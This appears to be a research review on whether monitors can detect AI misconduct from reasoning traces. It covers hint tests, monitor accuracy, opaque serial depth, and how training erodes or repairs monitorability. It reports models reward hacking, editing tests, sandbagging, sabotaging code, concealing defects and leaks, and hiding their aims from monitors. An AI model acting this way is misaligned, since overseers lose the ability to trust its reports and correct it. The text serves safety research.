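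Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. At least 40 of the 60 are due to the hint, so R is two thirds. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 30 of the 60, its observed rate is 0.50 and its score is 0.75. The score assumes that all 30 detections were among the 40 answers the hint caused. As *Learning to Be Monitored* points out, 20 of them could instead have been among the answers the model would have given anyway, leaving 10 out of 40. The true detection rate could be anything from 25% to 75%, and collecting more samples would not narrow that range. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026.

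Chance can also inflate the results if an experimenter keeps only the questions on which a hint seemed to work, because some will be there by luck and their measured effects will be too large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the released tests to the language model Beam, follows Guan and colleagues in using separate samples to select questions and to score them. It selects questions on which the effect is clearly above zero in one set of responses, then calculates the score from fresh responses.

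Specificity is even harder to measure because it requires cases in which the hint had no influence, and Bürger and colleagues argue that these experiments seldom provide them. A model may pick a different option because it distrusts the hint, and a monitor that reports the hint's influence would then be right but count as wrong. They therefore leave specificity out of their score, but acknowledge that a model could then get a perfect score by describing everything in the prompt as influential.

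*Learning to Be Monitored* shows how much the result depends on the monitor. Three monitors read the same traces from twelve tasks with planted cues or pressures. The table gives Guan and colleagues' detection score multiplied by specificity under the intervention, on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures in brackets use the lowest detection rate consistent with the data.

| Model that wrote the traces | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama 3.3-70B as monitor | GPT-OSS-120B as monitor |
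|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.1 (63.6) | 60.4 (56.0) | 75.9 (69.4) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 (64.3) | 59.5 (55.2) | 73.5 (68.3) |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 43.3 (36.0) | 48.1 (39.9) | 45.8 (36.6) |

All monitors in a row read the same text, so the gap of about 15 points between the best and worst monitors of Qwen3.5-4B comes entirely from the monitors. The weaker ones left evidence unused or raised more false alarms. Llama 3.3-70B is the worst monitor for both Qwen models and the best for Mistral, so the ranking of monitors also depends on the model being monitored. Mistral's scores are much lower under all three monitors, which suggests that its traces contain less evidence, though the questions on which the cues worked also differed between models.

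### What the tests have found

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally more monitorable, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). We would expect this if extra text tends to add information about the target property, but the DiffusionGemma study suggests that length is not decisive. DiffusionGemma, which generates text by diffusion, wrote shorter traces than the corresponding Gemma model on every test, yet its monitorability was similar.

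According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, showed lower monitorability than earlier models in the company's standard evaluations. OpenAI ran the tests both with and without incentives for the model to evade the monitor. The card describes monitorability as the extent to which the trace "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior", which is very close to the information criterion.

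For the monitor that sees only inputs and traces, the card measures monitorability by recall, also called sensitivity. A monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. A fall in recall is also ambiguous if only one monitor read the traces, because Astra's text may contain less evidence or may just be harder for that monitor to interpret.

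### Properties that the output does not settle

The framework of Anwar and colleagues assumes that the prompt and the output determine the target property, apart from chance. Outcome tests fit this assumption, but intervention tests don't, because a model that answers "B" gives the same output whether a hint or its own knowledge led it to that answer. Process tests generally don't fit either, since two different proofs can end in the same answer.

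Hidden motives fall outside the framework for the same reason. Bürger and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers are harmless, and the concern is why the model gave them. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to properties of the model's computation or of the model itself, such as its awareness of its own situation.

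If Y is a motive, the bound on δ still holds, because its proof uses only probabilities. But the division of I(O;Z|X) into two parts no longer works. A trace could reveal why a model acted without making the action any easier to predict, so information about the output would no longer be necessary for monitoring. Judging outputs perfectly would also no longer be enough to identify the motive.

In the billing example, the framework covers whether the function handles only the tested periods, which anyone can check by running the code on June. Whether the agent wrote it that way to pass the tests falls outside the framework, since an honest misreading could produce the same function. I(Y;Z|X) is still well defined for the agent's motive, but estimating it would require runs in which someone already knew the motive.

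## Whether meeting one criterion guarantees another

The billing example rules out most inferences from one of the three criteria to another. Such inferences would be useful because most tests establish only one criterion.

| If a trace meets the | must it also meet the | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| causal criterion | disclosure criterion? | No. The code uses trace C's arithmetic, but the trace never mentions the tests. |
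| causal criterion | information criterion? | Not always. Many monitors would learn nothing useful from trace C. |
| disclosure criterion | causal criterion? | No. Trace B reports a cheat that was already settled. |
| disclosure criterion | information criterion? | Only if the stated influence bears on the target property and the monitor recognizes it. |
| information criterion | causal criterion? | No. Trace B gives the cheat away without having helped to produce it. |
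| information criterion | disclosure criterion? | No. A careful monitor can infer the cheat from trace C. |

The billing cheat is easy, though. When the task is hard, a trace that helps produce the answer might have to be informative. This idea is the main theoretical reason for trusting trace monitors.

### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues start from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens. It can get back down to an earlier layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text. From this they build an argument with four premises:

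1. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps.
2. On these tasks, the written steps carry part of the computation.
3. People can read the steps, because models learn to write from human text and mostly go on using words as people do.
4. The most serious misconduct, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, requires planning of this kind.

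If all four hold, a model can't carry out serious misconduct without writing some of the necessary reasoning in readable form. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that a monitor will then catch the misconduct. They note that the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

The argument applies only to necessity, where a model has to reason aloud to do the task. Models also tend to reason aloud when they don't need to, and a model that writes "Let's hack" before an easy cheat shows only this propensity. Propensity is less dependable because a model could lose the habit, for instance if it learned that someone was reading its traces or if training penalized long ones. A model that needs the written steps can't omit them without failing at the task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the encouraging early evidence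 came from each.

Necessity is also a stronger condition than the causal criterion, because a model may rely on a trace it wrote even if it could have found the answer another way, as the addition experiments suggested.

### How much a model can compute between words

The first premise depends on how much computation the model can do between one written token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method breaks the model's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and marks the points where the model produces something readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable point. Since the same function can be computed in more than one way, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable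 size.

Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so in practice they calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. A trace of 1,000 tokens lets the model chain together about 1,000 such computations, but it has to write a token after each one. If it passed its activations straight back to itself instead, the unreadable chain could grow to more than 11 million operations. Some experimental designs do this, and the argument from necessity would not apply to them.

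*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) refines the measure by specifying which points count as readable. It finds that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

These figures support the claim that long reasoning has to pass through text, but it takes experiments to find out how much planning a model can do in 11,000 additions and multiplications. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that current models struggle with complex, multi-step planning when they can't write anything down, although what they can do without writing is growing.

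Low depth also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to ignore the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, so a token counts as readable even if training has made the trace illegible in practice. They recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

### Harm that takes little thought

The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They expect that plans that have to avoid detection will require it, but note that people are starting to trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks, where a harmful act may take hardly any reasoning. An agent with access to a company's backups could delete them with one command.

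The billing cheat needs no planning either. The tests state the expected results, so the agent only has to copy 20 and 9 into its code. It works the numbers out in trace C, but it didn't need to. Necessity is therefore no reason to expect the trace to show signs of this cheat.

Deliberate underperformance is a harder case. A model can give a wrong answer without writing out any steps. It might need written steps to do so consistently enough to pass for a real lack of ability, but nobody has shown that it must. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to help it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR didn't rely on the reasoning traces alone, since it also asked OpenAI for assurances about whether METR's results might be misleading.

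### What the written steps leave out

Even when a model needs its trace, the trace may be a poor account of what the model did. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of how a model reaches its answer, and can sometimes be read as logical steps towards it, but do not faithfully explain the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say something similar about their own measure: each readable point in a computation is a snapshot of part of its state, and a series of snapshots need not explain the algorithm. They add that language models often lay out their reasoning explicitly because they imitate people who write that way.

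The line "111 + 400 = 511" is a snapshot in this sense. It records a number that the model needs later but not how the model added the digits. An overseer can usually do without the details of the addition, but an omission matters more when the missing part is the aim, as in trace C.

The words might also carry a meaning that readers can't recover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can undetectably hide a message in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually work. This doesn't show that present models hide messages this way.

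### Clues that a model can use only in writing

The evidence that best supports the argument comes from tests in which the model had to write in order to do what the monitor was looking for. In one of these, published in August 2025 as *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer and studied whether an automated monitor could detect when a model was using a clue.

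In the usual hint test, a model can follow a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B" without any work, so the hint may not show up in the trace. This design instead uses a clue that gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation. A model that can't do the calculation internally has to write it out, where the monitor can see it. METR reports that when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for the monitor to detect this.

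The standard here is the information criterion, so a trace could pass even if it would count as "unfaithful" on a strict hint test for not crediting the hint.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this study and one by Emmons and colleagues as stress tests. Both studies used tasks that models could do well only with a reasoning trace, and found that models struggled to do them well while evading the monitor.

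METR concludes only that trace monitoring may be promising for detecting reasoning about complex harmful actions. Even this conclusion extrapolates from clues to harmful actions. A calculation that decodes a clue is easy to recognize because it has no other purpose, whereas much of the planning for sabotage might look like ordinary engineering.

### Necessary traces that hide an influence

Bürger and colleagues looked for the failure that the argument seems to rule out, and found it. They argue that a model may need a trace for the task without needing it for the property that the monitor is meant to detect. They distinguish four levels of necessity. The table adds what each would mean for a coding agent that games its tests.

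| Level | What the model needs the trace for | A coding agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | It could submit the two constants without writing a word. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to reason in writing to restructure a large program, but could add the special cases at the end without any. |
| 2 | Processing the monitored property | The aim of passing the tests subtly shapes many of its design steps. |
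| 3.m | Processing the property over at least m consecutive tokens | It has to work out at length how to pass the tests without a reviewer noticing. |

In their clearest experiment, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose patients with one of ten thyroid conditions, using up to 22 facts such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers counted the trace as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when made to answer immediately. To measure a fact's influence, they deleted the sentence that stated it, sampled at least 1,000 new traces, and compared how often the model was right. As in the hint tests, they calculated R, the minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced.

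R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The traces almost never presented either fact as a reason. The judge that read them distinguished using a fact from restating it, because models often begin by copying out the whole patient record. These percentages come only from cases in which the fact raised the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't describe the model's diagnoses in general. In those cases, though, a monitor reading the traces would have found almost no sign of the fact's influence.

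A further experiment tested whether the fact influenced the answer only at the last moment. The researchers took traces written without the fact and found the point where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They then inserted the fact into the prompt at that point, while holding the trace and the model's activations on it fixed. The answer moved by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, which puts these cases at level 2. Because the experiment fixed both the words and the activations, it doesn't show which of the two carried the influence.

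Bürger and colleagues conclude that these traces can't be rationalizations, because the model could not have reached the answer without them. That is right by the causal criterion, at least for the part of the trace written before the answer settled, but the traces still fail the disclosure criterion.

This is a counterexample to the idea that necessary traces are always informative, but it isn't an example of misconduct, since sex is a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis and the model had no reason to hide it. The same pattern would be worrying in a model that screens job applicants, where an overseer would want to catch an unstated influence of sex. The largest model tested has 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

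The result is compatible with METR's. Decoding a difficult clue takes a series of written steps devoted to it, while a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that traces become monitorable at level 3.m once m is large enough. They think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, where monitors performed almost perfectly, very likely reached that level. Even then, they don't consider monitorability strictly guaranteed, because a model could in principle write unrelated words while it works on the property internally.

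The argument from necessity is therefore strongest for misconduct that requires sustained thought, and gives little reason to expect that monitoring will detect a bias in otherwise honest reasoning. Developers also don't yet know which kinds of misconduct belong at which level, because nobody has measured this for dangerous behaviour.

### Four properties of oversight

Even a readable and faithful trace helps only if a monitor can detect dangerous behaviour with it, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) observes. Li and colleagues make this gap the centre of their paper. They separate four properties that people tend to run together:

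- Reasoning visibility means that an observer has access to some form of the model's reasoning.
- Mechanistic faithfulness means that the content of a reasoning step reflects the internal computation that produced the output.
- Behavioural monitorability means that a given kind of monitor detects the target property more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases held back for the test.
- Mechanistic localizability means that researchers can find a compact part of the model where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.

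Reading a trace requires visibility. Monitorability is a testable version of the information criterion. Mechanistic faithfulness overlaps with the causal criterion but also concerns the activations behind the text. Localizability corresponds to none of the three criteria, and a trace could meet all three even if the computation were spread across the whole model.

Li and colleagues use two case studies to argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In the first, a monitor fails despite some evidence of a causal link, and in the second, a monitor succeeds although nobody could verify that the traces were faithful.

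### A jury that had the answer key

The first study used 200 pieces of code that might contain a security flaw, such as writing past the end of allocated memory. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had to report whether each piece contained a flaw, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

The researchers fed the model's own text back to it and trained probes on its activations to detect three things: whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, and assessed exploitability. The probes reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but a classifier given only the words did about as well, so the probes may show only that the activations encode what the model is reading. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was the explanation that followed the reasoning block rather than the trace itself.

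In a stronger test, the researchers held the model's activations along the probe's direction for "identifies a vulnerability" at their average value while the model read the code and wrote its analysis. If the model uses that direction, this should change its conclusions more than doing the same to a random direction.

The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases under the intervention, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051). The model had originally identified a vulnerability in writing in 27 cases, and the intervention removed that step in 13 of them (p = 0.034). Both results are suggestive at best, because the researchers did not correct for running several tests and could read a verdict from both versions of the output in only 36 of the 59 cases. The intervention also changed the activations directly and the text only as a result, so it doesn't show that the written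 reasoning produced the verdict.

The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models. Each juror saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury decided by majority vote whether the analysis agreed with the reference on each of the three points, and fixed rules turned these decisions into an overall label of correct, partially correct or incorrect. Li and colleagues compared the labels with those of a person familiar with security analysis, and repeated the test on responses from two larger models. The baseline in the table is the score for calling every analysis correct.

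| Model that wrote the analysis | Cases | Jury accuracy | Baseline | Incorrect analyses that the jury caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 4 of 16 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0 of 8 |

In one case, the program set aside enough memory for two copies of a string. The model claimed that null characters inside it would make the program underestimate the string's length, so copying it would overflow the memory. This is wrong because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the length. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

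The jury's instructions may explain some errors of this kind. The jury checks whether the analysis matches the reference on existence, type and exploitability, but not whether the claimed mechanism makes sense, so a model could reach the listed conclusion for a bad reason and still pass. A version that required quoted evidence from the code was too strict, and the jury marked almost no analysis correct.

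The low accuracy may not be typical of the jury, because the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of cases that the monitor got wrong. On the simpler task of separating correct analyses from all others, the jury scored 0.66 against 0.53 for DeepSeek-14B, though the difference could be due to chance. A jury of models from three companies scored 0.71 on the same task, but one of its members returned a usable vote in only 15 of the 59 cases.

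The comparison with people still holds. A second expert, who had the same material as the jury, agreed moderately well with the first expert's labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. The material evidently held information that people could use but this jury could not, so training the model to write fuller traces would have addressed the wrong problem.

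However, the target property was the quality of an analysis, which is quite different from misconduct. An analysis can be honest but incorrect, and judging whether it is correct takes security expertise. A monitor that fails at this might still spot a plan to cheat on a test, as in trace A.

### A monitor that didn't need the trace

In the second study, Li and colleagues gave the same 14-billion-parameter model 398 multiple-choice questions, each in four versions. One had no hint, one presented a particular wrong option as a Stanford professor's view, one presented that option as the user's own view, and one moved a wrong option to the top of the list. The professor hint had the largest effect. With it, the model chose the suggested option on 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint.

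On a question about why Pope Urban II spoke of Jerusalem, the model first chose pilgrimage. It switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the professor endorsed that answer, but not when the user suggested it.

A monitor then had to separate answers the professor had changed from answers that had stayed correct. It scored perfectly, but on only 22 cases, half of each kind, so its true accuracy could be as low as 85%. The monitor again had the answer key, which is a more serious problem than the small sample. Every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged answer was right, so checking the final answer was enough. The study shows that a monitor with the key can detect the behaviour, but not that the trace helped.

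Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the professor's opinion took effect. They ran the model with and without the hint, copied activations from the run without it into the other, and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. If m is the model's preference for the correct option over the hinted one, then

restoration = (m after copying − m with hint) / (m without hint − m with hint).

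Suppose the preference is 4 without the hint and −2 with it, and copying at one site raises it from −2 to 1. That recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, so the restoration is half. A site that carries the professor's influence should show more restoration in cases where the hint changed the answer than in comparable cases where it didn't.

Only one of seven such tests, a scan over six layers and the last 24 token positions, showed this. The difference reversed both when the researchers patched the sites the scan had picked and when they tested the approach on cases held out from the selection. They conclude that they could not isolate a compact mechanism, but say this doesn't make the traces unfaithful.

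Part of the problem is the measure. Where the hint barely changed the model's preference, the denominator is close to zero, so a trivial shift can look like full restoration. The professor's influence may also not be concentrated in a few positions. If the hint mostly changed what the model wrote early on, as it did for some of the small models in the mediation experiments, the influence would be spread across the trace, and a scan of the last 24 positions could easily miss it.

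Because the trace was unnecessary for detection and its faithfulness remains unknown, the study provides little evidence about whether an unfaithful trace can support a good monitor. Trace B is a better example, but it is hypothetical. A more informative version of the study would withhold the answer key and include questions on which the model picks the professor's option even without the hint. The final answer would then be the same whether or not the professor had influenced it, so a monitor could succeed only by finding evidence in the reasoning.

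## How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Training shapes a model's reasoning trace as well as its answer, so a monitor shown to catch one model's misconduct may not catch the next model's. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training procedure, data or scale could make traces harder to monitor.

### Penalizing what the trace admits

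*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a monitor that the researchers ran while OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model of the time. The model had to add features to code so that all the tests passed. It found two ways to pass without doing the work, which were to end the program before all the tests had run and to make the test framework skip tests. Both methods spread to nearly every training environment. The researchers could find them afterwards with a simple text search and count how many cases the monitor had missed.

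The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was watching. The researchers compared its performance with and without the traces.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of alarms that involved one of the two hacks. It understates the monitor's accuracy because correct alarms about other kinds of cheating count as false alarms. Some of that other cheating was close to the billing cheat, such as when the model's code read the test files to extract the expected values. The traces added a great deal by the information criterion, whereas in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, a monitor missed more when it also had the trace. But the 95% applies only to hacks that a text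 search can find, and the researchers had not yet looked systematically for cheating that the monitor missed.

They then tested what happens when training penalizes incriminating traces. A less advanced agent could edit the tests, though its instructions forbade it. Under ordinary training, a monitor that read only the trace soon caught almost every such edit. The researchers trained a second agent whose reward also required that the monitor raise no alarm. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one typical case, the agent used its trace to consider a few strategies and name files to look at, then rewrote a test so that it would pass trivially.

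The penalty therefore led the agent to stop disclosing its aim, which this monitor had relied on. The experiment did not test the causal criterion, so we don't know whether the harmless-looking text helped the agent find the right file. The hack was also easy to hide, because editing a test takes little thought and the monitor couldn't see the edit. Baker and colleagues expect more complex hacks to be harder to carry out without mentioning them.

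Early in training, the penalty only helped. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized agent's undetected cheating began to rise quickly. The researchers could see this because they had an independent measure of cheating, which developers often lack. They therefore suggest leaving the trace out of the reward, even if this means accepting a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

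They also argue that overseers should care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. An "evil" thought that never influences an output does no harm, and nobody knows how to establish a model's true reasoning process. Instead of using the usual definition, they call a trace faithful with respect to a property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. This definition is essentially the information criterion.

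### Losses without a penalty

A developer can decide not to grade traces and still do so by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the traces of some models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

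Traces can also become less informative when nobody grades them. Anwar and colleagues trained small models in two environments with flawed rewards. In one, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a math problem. In the other, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and could earn full reward with an empty statement that compiled. Although the reward depended only on the output, the accuracy of a monitor fell sharply during training. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, and then exploited the flaw. Adding a penalty for triggering the monitor made this worse.

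The models probably stopped mentioning the exploit because doing so didn't affect their reward. Putting a minus sign in front of an answer takes no planning, so a trace that didn't mention it could get the same reward. However, the exploit was unusually easy to find because the mathematics prompt contained hints about it. The monitor was also a small model and might have missed clues that a better one would catch.

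What a model reads in training can have a similar effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels in which synthetic documents taught GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers. More documents then described a trace monitor and the threat of a shutdown if the monitor detected the concealment. None contained an example of disguised reasoning. Before this training, the model denied a defect in 0.7% of the cases where one existed. Afterwards it did so in 55.6%, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

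Training a model to write less is another risk. When the same researchers rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short correct solutions, its average score for legibility and coverage on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The drop is small, and the score isn't tied to any kind of misconduct. But tokens cost money, so developers have a reason to penalize length even if they never grade a trace's content.

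### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this finding came largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in tests without that instruction.

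OpenAI took those tests from the set by Guan and colleagues, added some others, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only traces, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap was because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and some traces were empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. This is a loss by the information criterion, but it doesn't show much about whether the remaining text misleads.

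On two tests, however, the gap persisted at equal lengths. One used health questions with a patient's opinion added. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave reasons that looked independent of it, which is a failure of disclosure. The other used coding tasks with no honest solution. Astra often presented its workaround as ordinary modularization, while Sol was more likely to describe it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. Astra's wording on the coding tasks is close to that of trace D.

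Monitors that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. On two tests this was a real gain, because Astra's final answers cited the planted cue more often. On another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitors did better on Astra because it hid the leak less well. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. A monitor that read everything still generally did worse on Astra.

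### Control of the trace and ability without it

Developers also try to anticipate evasion by measuring whether a model can control what it writes in its trace. OpenAI used CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks that Yueh-Han and colleagues described earlier in 2026. Each task pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. The score is the share of traces that comply. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

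Two of the printed examples show that control can have quite different consequences for a monitor. In one, Astra alternated uppercase and lowercase letters while it solved a physics problem, but a monitor could still follow every step. In the other, Astra was told not to think about a question on which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. That trace contains no information about the answer, which the model could presumably recall without writing anything down.

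Control is therefore a proxy, since it measures whether a model can shape its trace when asked, and none of the three criteria depends directly on that. A model with excellent control might never use it to hide anything. Even with poor control, a model might learn to leave out its aim if training penalizes stating it, as the agent in Baker and colleagues' study did, or it might never have needed to write its aim down.

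A model's ability to do tasks without a written reasoning trace is also a proxy. It bears most directly on necessity, the case where a model has to reason in writing to do the task. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning before it answered, the model could do many more tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra may still rely on the traces it does write, but the argument from necessity now applies to fewer tasks.

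The evasion tests are consistent with this. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on evaluations, Astra could do so in ways that went undetected by monitors built to catch underperformance. In a simulated environment, it could also sabotage OpenAI's own code without being flagged by a monitor that read only its reasoning traces. A highly sensitive monitor that read the whole record caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning.

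OpenAI hasn't established why control increased. The increase happened mainly during reinforcement learning and coincided with an increase in what the model can do without a trace. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces wasn't involved, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this leaves out pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of AI companies monitoring traces. The experiment with synthetic documents makes that explanation plausible, but those documents were far more concentrated than similar material would be in ordinary web text.

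### Rewarding information about the output

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. One method is to reward a model whenever a monitor reaches the right verdict from its trace. According to Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, earlier attempts brought limited and inconsistent gains. The method also requires someone to know the right verdict and, in advance, which kinds of misconduct to label.

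Anwar and colleagues avoid labels by rewarding mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. During training, the model makes n attempts at the same prompt x, each with a trace z and an output o. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the output, the reward for attempt i is

log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(p(oᵢ | x, z₁) + … + p(oᵢ | x, zₙ)) / n].

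The first term is high if the output is likely after its own trace. The second subtracts how likely the same output is on average across the n traces.

Suppose the billing agent makes four attempts, and the first submits the table of fixed values. Suppose also that this code has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. (Real programs have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the first trace had been about variable names, the code would have been about equally likely after all four traces, and the reward would have been close to zero.

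The calculation also shows that the objective doesn't reward an agent for admitting a cheat settled in advance, as in trace B, because that cheat is equally likely after every trace. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that the objective may also reward details that are useless to a monitor.

The researchers trained small Qwen models in three environments with a reward for the task, a penalty for alarming the monitor and this information reward. On the coding tasks, the model stopped the cheating it had learned from examples, and on the mathematics problems it never started using the exploit. On the Lean tasks, it exploited the flaw less often but did not stop. Monitor accuracy stayed high on the coding and mathematics tasks but did not stay as high on Lean, where accuracy and mutual information were only weakly related in every version of the training.

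The traces' coverage score rose from 0.8 to 2.6 out of 4 on the coding tasks. But the penalty for alarming the monitor also raised the score without the information reward, to 1.7 on the coding tasks and from 2.1 to 3.3 on mathematics, while making the monitor less accurate. Some of that rise may come from honest attempts, since the penalty slowed the growth of cheating. A developer who tracked only coverage would have missed the monitor's drop in accuracy.

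The most obvious way to game the reward is to copy the output into the trace. The researchers tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B on science questions under different prompts. The answer appeared at least twice in 3.8% of traces with an ordinary prompt, 55.1% when the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and 26.0% when it described the calculation and how to exploit it. A judge saw explicit gaming in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward. That conclusion is generous, because telling the model what the evaluator rewarded made more than half the traces repeat the answer and raised the estimated information by about a quarter.

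Copying could help a monitor that reads only the trace. If the billing agent wrote out its code there, the monitor could spot the two fixed values. But an overseer who already had the code would gain nothing, since the trace would contain no more about the agent's aim than before.

### Repairing a trace that has lost information

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same reward in a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor. Anwar and colleagues add a cap on the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also add a limit on how far the model's outputs after a given trace can move from those the original model would produce after the same trace. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which a harmless phrase means "cheat".

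They tried the method on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. The table gives the results on the same tasks.

| Model | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that solve the task | Cheats caught | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

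Without the limit, cheating fell furthest, but about two thirds of the attempts failed even the visible tests. With the limit, the model solved far more tasks and raised few false alarms, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less.

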